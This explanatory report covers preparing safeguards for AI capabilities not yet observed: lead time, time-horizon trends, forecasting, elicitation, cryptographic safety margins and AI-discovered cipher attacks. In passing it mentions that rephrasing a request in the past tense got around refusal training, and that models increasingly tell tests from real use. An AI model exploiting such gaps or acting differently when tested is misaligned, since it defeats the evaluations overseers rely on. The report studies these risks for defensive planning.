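# Designing safeguards against AI capabilities that have not yet been observed

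## What it means to prepare for a capability nobody has observed

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology spent eight years selecting encryption methods that a quantum computer should be unable to break, and published the first three as standards in August 2024 (NIST, 2024). Nobody had yet built a quantum computer that could break the older methods, though some experts thought one could appear within a decade.

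Safeguards against unobserved AI capabilities pose the same kind of problem. Some defences take years to design, test and install, so work on them has to start before anyone has seen what they are meant to defend against. NIST assessed 82 candidate algorithms from 25 countries before it settled on its standards. When it published them, Dustin Moody, the mathematician in charge, urged administrators to begin switching immediately because full integration would take time. AI adds a further difficulty because developers cannot always predict how a new model will behave until they have trained it, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Mathematicians, by contrast, can work out on paper what a large quantum computer would do to encryption.

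### Basic terms

A capability is something an AI system can do, such as writing a working program or explaining a laboratory procedure. A capability is unobserved if no one has yet seen an AI system use it, though systems may already have it or may gain it later. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time.

A safeguard is any measure that lowers the chance or severity of harm from an AI capability. Some safeguards apply to the model, such as training it to refuse dangerous requests. Others apply to the developer's conduct, such as stricter protection of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) against theft. Society can also adopt safeguards. For example, a sturdier power grid limits the damage from an AI-assisted attack, whoever launches it.

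Lead time is the time between the first usable sign of a capability and the first serious harm from it. A sign is usable only if someone can see and interpret it, since otherwise it gives nobody a reason to act. Suppose a safeguard takes five years to build and the lead time is two. To finish before the harm, work has to begin three years before the first sign, when the case for it rests entirely on forecasts and argument. If the same safeguard took one year, its builders could wait for the sign and still finish a year before the harm.

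### Four situations that look alike from outside

"Nobody has seen AI do that" can mean four different things, and a measure that helps with one may be useless for another.

The capability may be absent. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from the work of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, even though two of the six hold the top places on Epoch's own index of AI capabilities. This is a very clear negative finding, but it holds only for those models, on those tasks, as the tester ran them.

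Many negative findings fail that last condition, because a model can have a capability that nobody has yet brought out. Karnofsky (2024), in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, warned that a model which seems to lack an ability in testing may show it after different prompting, further training or access to more tools. Elicitation is testers' effort to get a model's best performance by such means. For example, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report a controlled test of GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, which anyone can download. The model built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each, by studying security fixes that had not yet reached users. The test did not change the model's weights, so anyone with the right tools and a modest budget could have got the same result earlier.

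Testers can also overestimate a model's abilities. As Karnofsky points out, a model may appear to have an ability when it has only memorised similar tasks. Models now distinguish tests from real use more often, which makes elicitation harder. Bengio and colleagues list this among the reasons that dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release.

In a third situation, a few people have seen the capability but have not disclosed it, so for everyone else who would have to build a defence it might as well be unobserved. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is a mild case. METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, had unusually deep access to Anthropic, a leading developer, to judge how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. The evaluators could publish their broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted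 most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Even the people who saw all the evidence were unsure how to interpret it. In a stronger case, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) are withholding details of weaknesses in widely used cryptography that unreleased models helped to uncover. Better testing of public models does little for outsiders in this situation, because leading companies have internal systems ahead of anything the public can use. Outsiders need someone to tell them about the capability, or at least to tell them what to fix.

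Finally, there are capabilities that nobody has imagined. Describing one would mean imagining it, so the only possible examples are past surprises. For instance, developers trained models to refuse harmful requests, and researchers then found that putting a request in the past tense could be enough to get around the training. This was a flaw in a safeguard more than a new capability, but it shows that developers can overlook something as ordinary as a change of tense. Bengio and colleagues cite it as evidence that testing before release cannot anticipate every way a system will fail. They call risks that no one is yet considering "unknown unknowns" and say it is hard to predict whether present safeguards will hold against them.

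### Specified and unspecified threats

People can describe a threat in detail years before it appears, if it ever does. The best-known example in AI is a model that could guide a novice through making a biological weapon. Amodei (2023) described this threat to a US Senate subcommittee in July 2023, in *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D.*, on behalf of Anthropic, which he heads. Anthropic had spent six months studying the question with biosecurity experts. Certain steps in causing harm with biology require specialised knowledge that textbooks and search engines do not supply, and the models of the day could fill in some of these steps, though "incompletely and unreliably". Amodei extended the trend by two or three years and saw a substantial risk that models would fill in all the missing pieces. Karnofsky later defined the threat more precisely as a model able to advise a malicious person,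 back and forth, until that person had a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon.

The two to three years have passed, and the evidence is mixed. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a randomised trial of novices working in a real laboratory. According to the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), access to mid-2025 AI models did not significantly improve the ability to complete the tasks among the trial's 153 participants, although those with access got somewhat further through the intermediate steps. The trial's estimates make an average improvement of more than 2.6-fold unlikely.

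The results are very different for tasks done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) concludes that AI models can bring people with little training in biology up to expert level or above on such tasks, and the review reports that novices with AI were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet. The laboratory trial is a better guide to the threat Amodei and Karnofsky described, because making a weapon is physical work. But it is also more dated, since its models are more than a year old and the review finds that newer ones give more help.

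No experiment is likely to settle whether a model could meaningfully help a novice produce and release a weapon. Testing this directly would require volunteers to do it, so researchers use harmless stand-ins for the hardest parts and infer the rest. Developers have had to act on this indirect evidence. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several developers released new models with additional safeguards because they could not rule out through testing that the models would provide such help. Experts had described this possibility to legislators two years earlier, but nobody had seen it happen.

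An unspecified threat is one whose mechanism is unknown to those who must defend against it. In the purest case, even the kind of harm is unclear, which makes direct action hard. Amodei acknowledged this difficulty with the long-term risks of highly autonomous AI, which he called too abstract and distant to approach easily through policy. He suggested working on nearer risks as practice for them.

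Most real cases lie between these extremes, because defenders often know only part of a threat. They may know the target but not the route, or the route but not the date. The same testimony that described the biological threat in some detail included only a suspicion that similar misuse might be possible in the cyber, chemical and nuclear domains. NIST's planners knew what kind of machine they feared and which mathematical problems it would solve, but not when anyone would build one. They also worried about attacks on the new methods themselves, though no one could describe such attacks. So one of the three standards is a backup for the main digital signature standard and uses different mathematics, and NIST kept evaluating more algorithms in case an attack defeated all three.

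### Two errors and the evidence dilemma

Anyone deciding whether to prepare for an unobserved capability can err by preparing for one that never appears or by being unprepared for one that does.

Preparing for what never comes costs money and slows useful work. It can also do lasting damage if an institution builds itself around a measure that does not help. A subtler mistake is to foresee a danger but misjudge its form. Some governments require stricter risk management for models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Developers have since found ways to make a model more capable by giving it more computing power when it answers. Bengio and colleagues observe that this may undermine such thresholds, which rule-makers chose when training was the main way to make models more capable.

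Being unprepared for a capability means suffering whatever harm it causes, and some harms are irreversible. For instance, a developer that has published a model's weights cannot recall them, no matter what people later discover the model can do.

Even in hindsight, we can't always tell which error someone made. If no novice ever builds a weapon with the help of a model released in 2025, the extra safeguards may be the reason, or the models may never have been good enough to help. Both explanations fit the absence of a disaster, so sceptics and supporters could still disagree about whether the safeguards were wasted.

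Bengio and colleagues call the resulting choice the "evidence dilemma". AI capabilities change quickly, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is difficult to assess. Policymakers who act on limited evidence may introduce ineffective or even harmful measures, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society vulnerable. The dilemma arises because scientists do not yet understand the models well enough to measure them reliably, and because developers hold information that outsiders lack. Even with more evidence, companies under competitive pressure would still have reasons to favour speed over safety, and governments would still have trouble coordinating.

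The *International AI Safety Report* presents the dilemma without favoring either side and makes no policy recommendations. But the dilemma is harder for some safeguards than for others. If a safeguard can be built within the lead time, waiting for evidence adds little risk. If it takes longer, deciding to wait for proof is in effect deciding to go without the safeguard when the harm first occurs.

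Frontier AI is moving very fast in late 2026, while major legislation typically takes years. Bogaart and colleagues reported in November that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174 on Epoch's capabilities index, above what the earlier trend predicted, and that the amount of new computing capacity coming into use for AI doubles every nine months. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models are also quickly getting better at the kinds of work that go into AI research, and that these abilities are becoming harder to measure.

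### Five kinds of safeguard

Engineers, developers and governments have five main ways to act before they have the evidence, which differ in how much anyone must foresee. A safety margin is strength beyond what the best known attack or the latest measurement requires, so that a system can survive an attack moderately worse than any yet seen. Crypto-agility is the ability to replace cryptographic algorithms in running systems without losing security or interrupting service, so designers do not have to guess which algorithm will fail. A tripwire evaluation tests whether a model has, or is close to having, a tripwire capability, which is one defined in advance as calling for stronger safeguards. A staged commitment is a series of promises to have specific safeguards in place if a model has a specific capability, with stricter safeguards at each higher threshold and a delay if they are not ready.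 A threat-agnostic defence, such as stronger critical infrastructure, works against many threats without anyone having to identify them first.

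## How much warning a new AI capability gives

Whether builders can safely wait for evidence depends on the lead time. Cryptographers have a simple way to check whether it is already too late to wait.

### The lead-time condition

Mosca (2015), in *Cybersecurity in an era with quantum computers*, argued that organisations need to replace vulnerable encryption before anyone builds a large quantum computer, and that those with long-lived secrets need to do so even sooner. The reason is that an attacker can copy encrypted messages today, store them, and read them once a suitable machine exists. The rule that bears Mosca's name, Mosca's inequality, compares three periods, all counted from today:

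- *x* is the number of years the data must stay secret.
- *y* is the number of years it will take to move to new encryption.
- *z* is the number of years until someone can break the old encryption.

The data is at risk if *x* + *y* > *z*. People keep sending messages under the old encryption until the move is complete, in year *y*. The last of those messages must stay secret for another *x* years, until year *x* + *y*. If the encryption breaks before then, in year *z*, an attacker who stored the message can read it while it still needs to be secret.

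Suppose a hospital must keep records secret for 10 years, needs 8 years to change its systems, and uses encryption that will hold for 15. The first two numbers add up to 18, so the hospital is three years late. Records it sends in the next five years will no longer be sensitive when the encryption breaks, but even if it starts now, it will expose the records it sends in the three years after that. If it waited for the first code-breaking machine before starting, it would expose 18 years of records.

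The hospital knows *x* from its own rules and can estimate *y* from earlier upgrades. It is much less sure of *z*, which depends on what other people discover. An advance in mathematics, perhaps one found by AI, could suddenly shorten *z*.

For most harms from AI, *x* is zero. A utility that strengthens its power grid this year is better protected against next year's attack, whatever the attacker collected beforehand. The starting point also differs, because someone who waits for evidence starts building at the first usable sign. Under the lead-time condition, waiting fails when the build time is longer than the lead time.

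Build time has to include the months people spend confirming the sign, agreeing to act and finding the money. With a lead time of 12 months, a safeguard that takes nine months to build will be a month late if its builders first spend four months arguing about whether the sign is real.

Published model weights are the main case in AI where *x* is more than zero, because developers cannot recall them. As with stored messages, a later discovery can make an earlier decision harmful, so any safeguard that depends on limiting access must be ready before release.

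### How far models advance in the meantime

The lead time for a capability that has not appeared is unknown, but there are measurements of how quickly models change. The best known is METR's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that a model completes half the time. METR times people on a large set of mostly software tasks, has models attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve that relates a model's success rate to the human time. The horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%.

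In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues found that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks. At that rate, the horizon grows by a factor of 2^(*b*/3.6) during the *b* months it takes to build a safeguard.

| Time to build | Growth in time horizon | A 27-hour horizon becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.8 times | 48 hours |
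| 6 months | 3.2 times | 86 hours |
| 12 months | 10 times | 270 hours |
| 24 months | 100 times | 2,700 hours |

If a safeguard takes 12 months to develop, it would therefore have to work against models with horizons about ten times longer than those its designers could test. A 270-hour task is nearly seven weeks of full-time work for a person. If the designers had assumed that an attack of that length would always need a skilled human team, they would have to revisit that assumption before finishing the safeguard.

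This calculation assumes that the trend continues, which it can't do forever. Five years of growth at the same rate would turn 27 hours into about 1,400 years of full-time work. An essay from early 2026, *METR Time Horizons*, put the growth at about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. It predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding good results) made up a sizable share of spending on computing power. The November figure is still about tenfold a year, so growth had not slowed by then. But even under METR's older estimate of a doubling every seven months, models' horizons would more than triple before a 12-month safeguard was ready.

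The calculation also treats every tenfold increase as an equal step. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) dropped that assumption and recalculated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Between two and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for the models, so going from three minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. Outside that range, difficulty rose fairly steadily with the logarithm of the time people needed. This makes the extrapolation more reasonable for current models than for those of a few years ago, but tasks that take weeks lie at or beyond the edge of the data. Even after METR enlarged its task set in *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), only 31 of the 228 tasks took people eight hours or more.

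The human times are uncertain too. METR averages the times of people who completed a task, and estimates the time when nobody did. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, carried this uncertainty through the analysis and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. A 10% change in the 3.6-month doubling time would put a year's growth between about eightfold and thirteenfold. The horizons themselves were much less certain than the doubling time, since a systematic error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR recruited stronger people for the harder tasks, which could also change the doubling time.

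The most important assumption is that progress on METR's tasks reflects progress on the capability the safeguard is meant to address. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR also asked models to design new tests of AI systems, which calls for judgement, and its staff found none of the tests useful. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds faster progress on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Software can check answers in these fields, which makes them easy to train on. Some dangerous work can be checked in the same way. For example, a program written to break into a computer either works or doesn't, so the tenfold figure is a better guide to cyberattacks than to persuasion or long-term strategy.

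### The dispute over emergent abilities

None of this would help much if dangerous capabilities arrived in sudden jumps. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) described abilities that were absent in smaller models and present in larger ones, and that nobody could have predicted by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer et al., 2023) replied that the jumps depend heavily on how testers grade the answers, and that a jump on one measure can be a smooth rise on another, according to the summary in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark et al., 2025).

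To see how this can happen, suppose a task has ten steps, a model is equally likely to get each step right, and testers give credit only when all ten are right.

| Success on each step | Success on the whole task |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 3% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 99% | 90% |

Tracking the steps would have given plenty of warning of the ability, even though someone who saw only the right-hand column would report that it appeared suddenly.

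The reply suggests that testers can get an early sign, but they have to choose the right steps to track before the jump, which is hard for a threat that nobody has described. The jump itself also matters, because if an attack fails unless every part works, its victims will experience the sudden change in the right-hand column, however smoothly the parts improved. More recent research has mostly examined how large forecasting errors are.

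### How well people have forecast test scores

Pimpale and colleagues compared six forecasting methods on past results from 38 models. Two of the methods predicted a benchmark score directly from a model's release date or the computing power used to train it. The other four first predicted a general measure of ability, then converted it into a score with an S-shaped curve. The most accurate of these four used a single number summarising a model's results on many benchmarks as the general measure. Its typical error for leading models was about 8 percentage points, compared with 12 or 13 for the direct methods.

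For their real forecasts they used a slightly less accurate version, based on public ratings from people who compare two models' answers. In February 2025 they forecast that by January 2026 the best systems would solve 87% of SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real software bugs. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that the result was 81% and that the median forecaster in its comparison had predicted 88%. These are good forecasts for scores on an established test about a year ahead.

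The same forecasters underestimated progress on Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark, partly because many expected developers to keep quiet about high scores to avoid scrutiny. They were partly forecasting what companies would disclose, which defenders also have to do.

Dates are much harder to forecast than scores, but deciding when to start building a safeguard requires a date. Pimpale and colleagues expected AI to match the expert baseline on RE-Bench, a set of AI research engineering tasks, around December 2026, with a 95% interval from August 2025 to May 2033. Even for SWE-Bench Verified, where they had far more data, the interval for reaching 90% was almost two years wide. A safeguard that takes a year to build could therefore be ready a year too early or a year too late. The backtests also used periods as short as two months, so they are weak evidence of accuracy over several years.

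People who follow the field closely have similar trouble. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) revisits a January 2026 forecast that the longest time horizon would be about 24 hours at the end of the year. The best measured horizon was then about five hours. After a new model reached about 12 hours in February, Cotra, a researcher at METR, raised the forecast to more than 100 hours. METR reported 27 hours in November, so the revised forecast may have been further off than the original. The comparison is rough because METR had changed its tasks by then.

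Cotra had little evidence to work with, because the 95% interval for the February model ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The test had too few hard tasks, and adding more is expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost more than a million dollars.

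All of these forecasters were extending a series of earlier results, but someone preparing for an unobserved capability may have only a description of it. *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models* (2025) studied a situation closer to that one, in which AI models predicted benchmark scores from written descriptions, without running the tests. The best model's predictions were off by about 15 percentage points on average. These predictions could help someone decide which tests to run first, but they are too imprecise to show whether a model has crossed a threshold.

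### Forecasting rare behaviour

A model can also do something harmful so rarely that an ordinary test misses it. Suppose each request has a one in 100,000 chance of producing dangerous instructions. A test with 1,000 requests would have a 99% chance of finding nothing. After release, 100,000 such requests would have a 63% chance of producing the instructions at least once.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) developed a way to estimate this kind of risk from a small test. They measure how likely each request is to produce the harmful answer, even if the model almost always refuses. Most of the danger comes from the few riskiest requests, so they take the ten highest probabilities and convert each one, *p*, into a score, −log(−log *p*). Based on extreme value theory, the statistics of rare events such as record floods, they expect the highest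 scores to rise in a roughly straight line with the logarithm of the number of requests. They extend this line to estimate how risky the worst request will be in a much larger set.

They tried this on requests for instructions to make 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances. When they used 900 requests to predict the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. Across all test sizes, 72% were that close. The method underestimated the risk about a third of the time, compared with 72% of the time for a simpler statistical method. An underestimate could lead a developer to release a model it should have held back.

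A tenfold error is large, but an estimate that rough is still useful when the alternative is a test that found nothing. The method has two main limits. It assumes that later requests resemble the test requests, whereas real attackers change their approach when one fails. It also measures the probability only of harmful behaviours that someone has already specified, so it gives no warning of others.

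### From a test score to what people can do

Predicting a test score is different from predicting what people will be able to do with a model. Forecasts of the latter have included both overestimates and underestimates.

AI Digest's *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* describes a survey of 421 people, taken between November 2024 and January 2025. According to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, their combined forecasts for 2025 were about right on benchmarks but too low on revenue. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* says the respondents underestimated the leading companies' total revenue by a factor of about two. Revenue is only a rough guide to what people do with AI.

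In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) found a gap in the other direction by comparing benchmark-based time horizons with OpenAI and Google data on how well their models handle real work inside the two companies. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark-based horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend implied. If real work is the better guide, time horizons will grow by much less than a factor of ten while developers build a safeguard that takes 12 months.

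The comparison is imperfect because Naam estimated the benchmark horizons from a general capabilities index instead of measuring them directly, and because a company's real workload may include tasks that nobody could complete. But these weaknesses are unlikely to explain a gap of more than thirtyfold. The gap is also consistent with the biology experiments, in which AI helped novices far more on a computer than in a laboratory.

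This shouldn't reassure safeguard builders too much, because attackers don't need as much reliability as employers do. A company won't hand over a job to a system that fails nine times out of ten, but an attacker may find that system good enough if they can easily try again and can tell at once when an attempt has worked. For this kind of misuse, the important moment is when the success rate rises above zero, and a forecast of the average score may miss it.

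### Capabilities that testers have not brought out

Weak elicitation can delay the first sign of a capability. Pimpale and colleagues tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, with a simple scaffold, which is software that gives a model tools and manages its work. The model could run commands, run Python code and edit files, and it solved about 33% of the problems in SWE-Bench Verified, a coding benchmark. With the best public scaffold, the same model solved 62.2%. A tester who used only the simple scaffold would have missed almost half of what the model could do on this benchmark.

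Some of that gain would not carry over to other work, because the best scaffolds often include instructions written for a particular benchmark. On Cybench, the forecasts for weak and strong elicitation differed by only 11 points. Pimpale and colleagues think this is probably because people had put much less effort into elicitation on Cybench. A small measured gain can therefore mean either that better elicitation would add little or that few people have tried to improve it.

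Pimpale and colleagues expected AI to reach 90% on SWE-Bench Verified around March 2026 with strong elicitation, but not until January 2028 with their simple scaffold. A defender who relied on the simple scaffold could see that score almost two years after a determined user had the capability, which is longer than many safeguards take to build.

This problem is likely to grow. Bengio and colleagues report that improvements increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after a model's initial training, such as fine-tuning it for particular tasks and giving it more computing power to answer. Outsiders with the model's weights can do much of this too. A test result can therefore go out of date even when the underlying model stays the same.

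### The adaptation buffer

A second source of warning is the time between the first model with a capability and the point when almost anyone can use it. Helen Toner, a researcher on AI policy, called this period the "adaptation buffer" in 2025. The first model to reach a new level usually belongs to one of a few companies, which can limit who uses it and watch for misuse. Later, other developers match it, and some publish their weights. In between, defenders know what is coming and can prepare. They may even be able to use the new model to prepare, for example to find and fix software flaws before attackers have the same help.

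The length of the buffer depends largely on how far open-weight models lag behind the leading closed ones. With a six-month lag, open-weight models would have time horizons about a third as long as the leaders' at METR's doubling rate. A safeguard that takes four months to build would be ready in time if work started when the first model with the capability appeared, but one that takes a year would be six months late. The lag can differ between capabilities, so an average over many benchmarks may be misleading for the capability that matters. The cheap attacks on Firefox with GLM 5.3 show that open-weight models can already do some of the work that worries defenders.

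Several things can make the buffer shorter than the lag suggests:

- **Late recognition.** The buffer is useful only from the moment that someone notices the capability. If the first developer tests with weak elicitation, much of the time may pass before anyone knows there is something to prepare for.
- **Secrecy.** If a developer does not disclose a capability, outside defenders lose the time before the first public sign.
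- **Better use of old models.** A new scaffold can give an open-weight model a capability that it seemed to lack at release, without any new training.
- **Copying and theft.** Other developers can train their models on a leading model's answers. A thief who steals the weights of a closed model gets the capability at once.

The buffer also protects against only some harms. It is most useful when the danger comes from large numbers of people, such as novices who could not cause the harm without AI. It gives no time if the first model causes harm through its own actions, or if its developer sells access to it and an attacker gets past the safeguards on the first day. Attackers can adopt a new tool faster than everyone else, so slow adoption of AI may not provide the further warning that some people expect.

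## Safety margins in cryptography and in AI testing

If a warning may come late or never, defenders can rely on a safety margin, which is strength beyond what they currently need. Cryptographers have measured their margins for decades, so their records show how much a margin can withstand and which surprises defeat it.

### Why AES has more rounds than it seems to need

The Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), which NIST adopted in 2001, is the most widely used block cipher. It scrambles a block of data by repeatedly applying the same mixing function, called a round. The versions with 128-, 192- and 256-bit keys have 10, 12 and 14 rounds. An attacker who knows no shortcut has to try keys one by one, and a 128-bit key has 2^128 possible values.

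Cryptographers look for shortcuts by attacking weakened versions with fewer rounds. Aumasson (2019), in *Too Much Crypto*, reviewed two decades of these attempts. The main results for the 128-bit version were:

| Rounds attacked | Operations needed | Practical? |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2^16.5 | Yes |
| 6 | 2^44 | Nearly, but it needs a lot of data |
| 7 | 2^99 | No |
| 10 (the full cipher) | 2^126 | No, and really no cheaper than trying every key |

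AES-128 has a safety margin of three rounds, because the standard uses ten and the best real shortcut reaches seven. The seven-round attack is itself only theoretical, since it would need about 270 million times the capacity of all the hard drives shipped in 2016.

Those three rounds protect against attacks that nobody has described. A shortcut relies on a pattern in the input that leaves a trace in the output, and each round makes that trace fainter, whatever the pattern is. Going from six rounds to seven raised the number of operations an attack needs from 2^44 to 2^99. If someone invents a technique that reaches the eighth round, two more rounds will still protect the cipher while cryptographers decide what to do.

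Extra rounds don't protect against an attacker who steals the key or exploits a programmer's mistake. A quantum computer searching for the key would also gain about as much against 20 rounds as against ten, so the defence against that search is a longer key.

### The dispute over how much is enough

A large safety margin makes a cipher slower, because doubling the number of rounds roughly doubles the running time. Aumasson argues that many designs have far more rounds than they need. Designers who enter a cipher in a competition add rounds so that an early attack won't eliminate it. After the cipher becomes a standard, the experts who could safely lower the number have little to gain from doing so. Attacks on the leading designs have improved very slowly, and real systems nearly always fail for other reasons, such as buggy software.

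The paper proposes nine rounds for AES-128, which would make it about 1.1 times as fast. It also proposes cutting SHA-3, a standard for condensing data into a short fingerprint, from 24 rounds to 10, and ChaCha, a cipher used in web traffic, from 20 to 8. These cuts would make SHA-3 about 2.4 times as fast and ChaCha about 2.5 times as fast.

Bruce Schneier, a security expert whom the paper quotes as an opponent, said in 2009 that "Cryptography is all about safety margins." His rule was that if people can break *n* rounds of a cipher, its designers should use two or three times *n*. Researchers had just found new attacks on the longer-key versions of AES, and he suggested raising AES-128 to 16 rounds to avoid revising the standard repeatedly. The attacks worked only if the victim used several related keys, which is unusual, and they never became a practical threat.

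Aumasson's own survey contains some evidence for caution. The designers of Kravatte, a relative of SHA-3, chose only four rounds for part of the design, and other researchers then found attacks that in theory needed less computation than the designers had intended to allow. The January 2020 version of the paper also contains a slip that makes a weakened cipher look safer than it would be. It says that ten billion processors, each trying ten billion keys a second, would take more than 12,000 years to make 2^80 tries. The correct figure is about 12,000 seconds, or a little over three hours. Nobody has that many processors of that speed, but an attack requiring 2^80 tries is closer to feasible than the example implies.

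The case for trimming rounds is weak for AES-128, because it would remove a third of the margin for a speed gain of about 10%. It is stronger for SHA-3, where the proposed ten rounds would still be well above the five or six that practical attacks reach. For ChaCha, eight rounds would leave a margin of just one round. These judgements depend on attacks continuing to improve as slowly as they did when only people were looking for them.

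### Diversity as a second kind of margin

Designers of ciphers like AES can always add more mixing. Public-key cryptography, which lets strangers agree on a secret key or check each other's signatures, gives designers less freedom. As the cryptographer Matthew Green explains on the blog Cryptography Engineering, it needs a mathematical problem that is easy in one direction and hard to reverse without a secret key. People have found only a handful of suitable problems, and too few researchers have studied them for anyone to be certain that no good attacks remain to be found.

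In cryptography, a longer key works well as a safety margin as long as each added bit greatly increases the computation needed for an attack. But it may add very little protection if someone finds a flaw in the underlying problem. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) cites SIKE, a candidate in NIST's post-quantum competition that researchers eventually broke in an hour on a laptop.

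Diversity, meaning a second scheme based on different mathematics, protects against that kind of surprise. NIST's two main post-quantum standards, ML-KEM for agreeing on keys and ML-DSA for signatures, both rely on lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. SLH-DSA, the backup for signatures, relies on hash functions instead. Its signatures are between 7,856 and 49,856 bytes, compared with 2,420 to 4,627 for ML-DSA, according to Bureaucracy Times' *The Government Wants You to Hurry. The Backup Plan Isn't Built* (2026). Diversity here requires larger signatures, much as adding rounds reduces speed.

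Key exchange has no finished backup. In March 2025, NIST chose HQC, which is based on error-correcting codes, as the backup and expected a draft standard in about a year. Bureaucracy Times reports that in October 2026 NIST still listed the standard as under development and had no plans for another. A backup would also come too late to protect messages that attackers have already stored.

A hybrid avoids that delay by using two schemes at once, so an attacker has to break both. The most common combination on the web pairs ML-KEM with an elliptic curve, an older kind of public-key method that quantum computers threaten. If ML-KEM has a flaw that ordinary computers can exploit, the elliptic curve still protects the message. *NIST IR 8547 Final* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that NIST has confirmed a way for hybrid key exchange to pass its validation. *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (Valsorda, 2026)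 reports that the US National Security Agency (NSA), which long advised against hybrids, now accepts them.

A hybrid adds less protection if its two halves can fail together. Suppose each half has a 5% chance of failing within ten years. If the failures are independent, the chance that both fail is 0.25%. If instead 2 of those 5 percentage points come from a single advance that would break both halves, the chance rises to about 2.1%, which is about eight times as high. A quantum computer would be such an advance for many pairs of schemes, and a much better AI mathematician might be another.

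### The July results on ciphers

In July 2026, Anthropic reported that its AI model Claude Mythos Preview had improved the best attack on seven-round AES-128. The earlier attack had to guess a value with 256 possibilities. The model found a way to avoid that guess, which adds some computation but makes the attack 200 to 800 times faster overall. The new attack still takes 2^89 operations, as Cryptography Engineering notes, and an attacker would first have to get the victim to encrypt 2^105 chosen messages.

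The attack reached seven rounds, the same number as in 2013, so AES's three-round margin is unchanged. Aumasson's nine-round version would also have withstood the attack, with two rounds to spare, so the result doesn't settle the dispute over AES.

A less publicised finding is more worrying for anyone who wants to reduce the number of rounds in a cipher. LEA, a cipher for small devices, has 24 rounds in its full version. The best attack on a 13-round version used to need 2^86 operations, too many to be practical. The model found one that runs in under an hour on a desktop computer. A designer who had relied on the old figure and settled for 13 rounds would now have a broken cipher. The 11 extra rounds, which could have seemed excessive, keep LEA safe from this attack.

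These searches were cheap by the standards of the field. The model found the AES attack in about a week at a cost of roughly $100,000, while two Anthropic researchers needed nearly a month to check it. Designers chose today's margins when skilled people needed years to find a new attack. If searches keep getting cheaper, a margin that once seemed likely to last several decades may last much less time.

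### How HAWK lost its case

The other July result did much more damage. HAWK, a lattice-based signature scheme, had passed two rounds of expert review over two years as a candidate for an additional NIST standard. Anthropic reports that the same model took about 60 hours to find a symmetry in HAWK's lattice that nobody had exploited. An earlier paper had shown that such a symmetry would permit an attack, but not whether an attacker could find one.

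The Hacker News (2026) gives Anthropic's estimates for all three sizes of the scheme:

| Version | Estimated cost before | Estimated cost after |
|---|---|---|
| HAWK-256 | 2^64 | 2^38 |
| HAWK-512 | 2^150 | 2^108 |
| HAWK-1024 | 2^288 | 2^182 |

The figures for the two larger versions count logic gates, the elementary steps of a computer. The designers published HAWK-256, a deliberately weak version, as a challenge. *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* (2026) reports that the model recovered working keys for two HAWK-256 challenges in a few hours on one server. A separate team attacked HAWK by a different mathematical route with help from OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Two successful attacks at about the same time suggest that any group with a strong enough model could have found weaknesses in the scheme.

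Anthropic describes the attack as halving HAWK's key strength. The exponents in the table fall by less, between 28% and 41%, but no reasonable margin in a single key size would have covered the loss. The attack reduced the work needed to break HAWK-512 by a factor of 2^42, or about four trillion.

Choosing larger keys than seemed necessary would have protected HAWK users from the attack, because HAWK-1024 is still much stronger than HAWK-512 was thought to be before it. But HAWK's appeal was its efficiency, and the larger keys lose most of that, so the scheme had little to offer anyone willing to use them. The newsletter Qtonic Quantum reports that the designers withdrew HAWK 17 hours after the attack became public, though Anthropic had told them about it in June.

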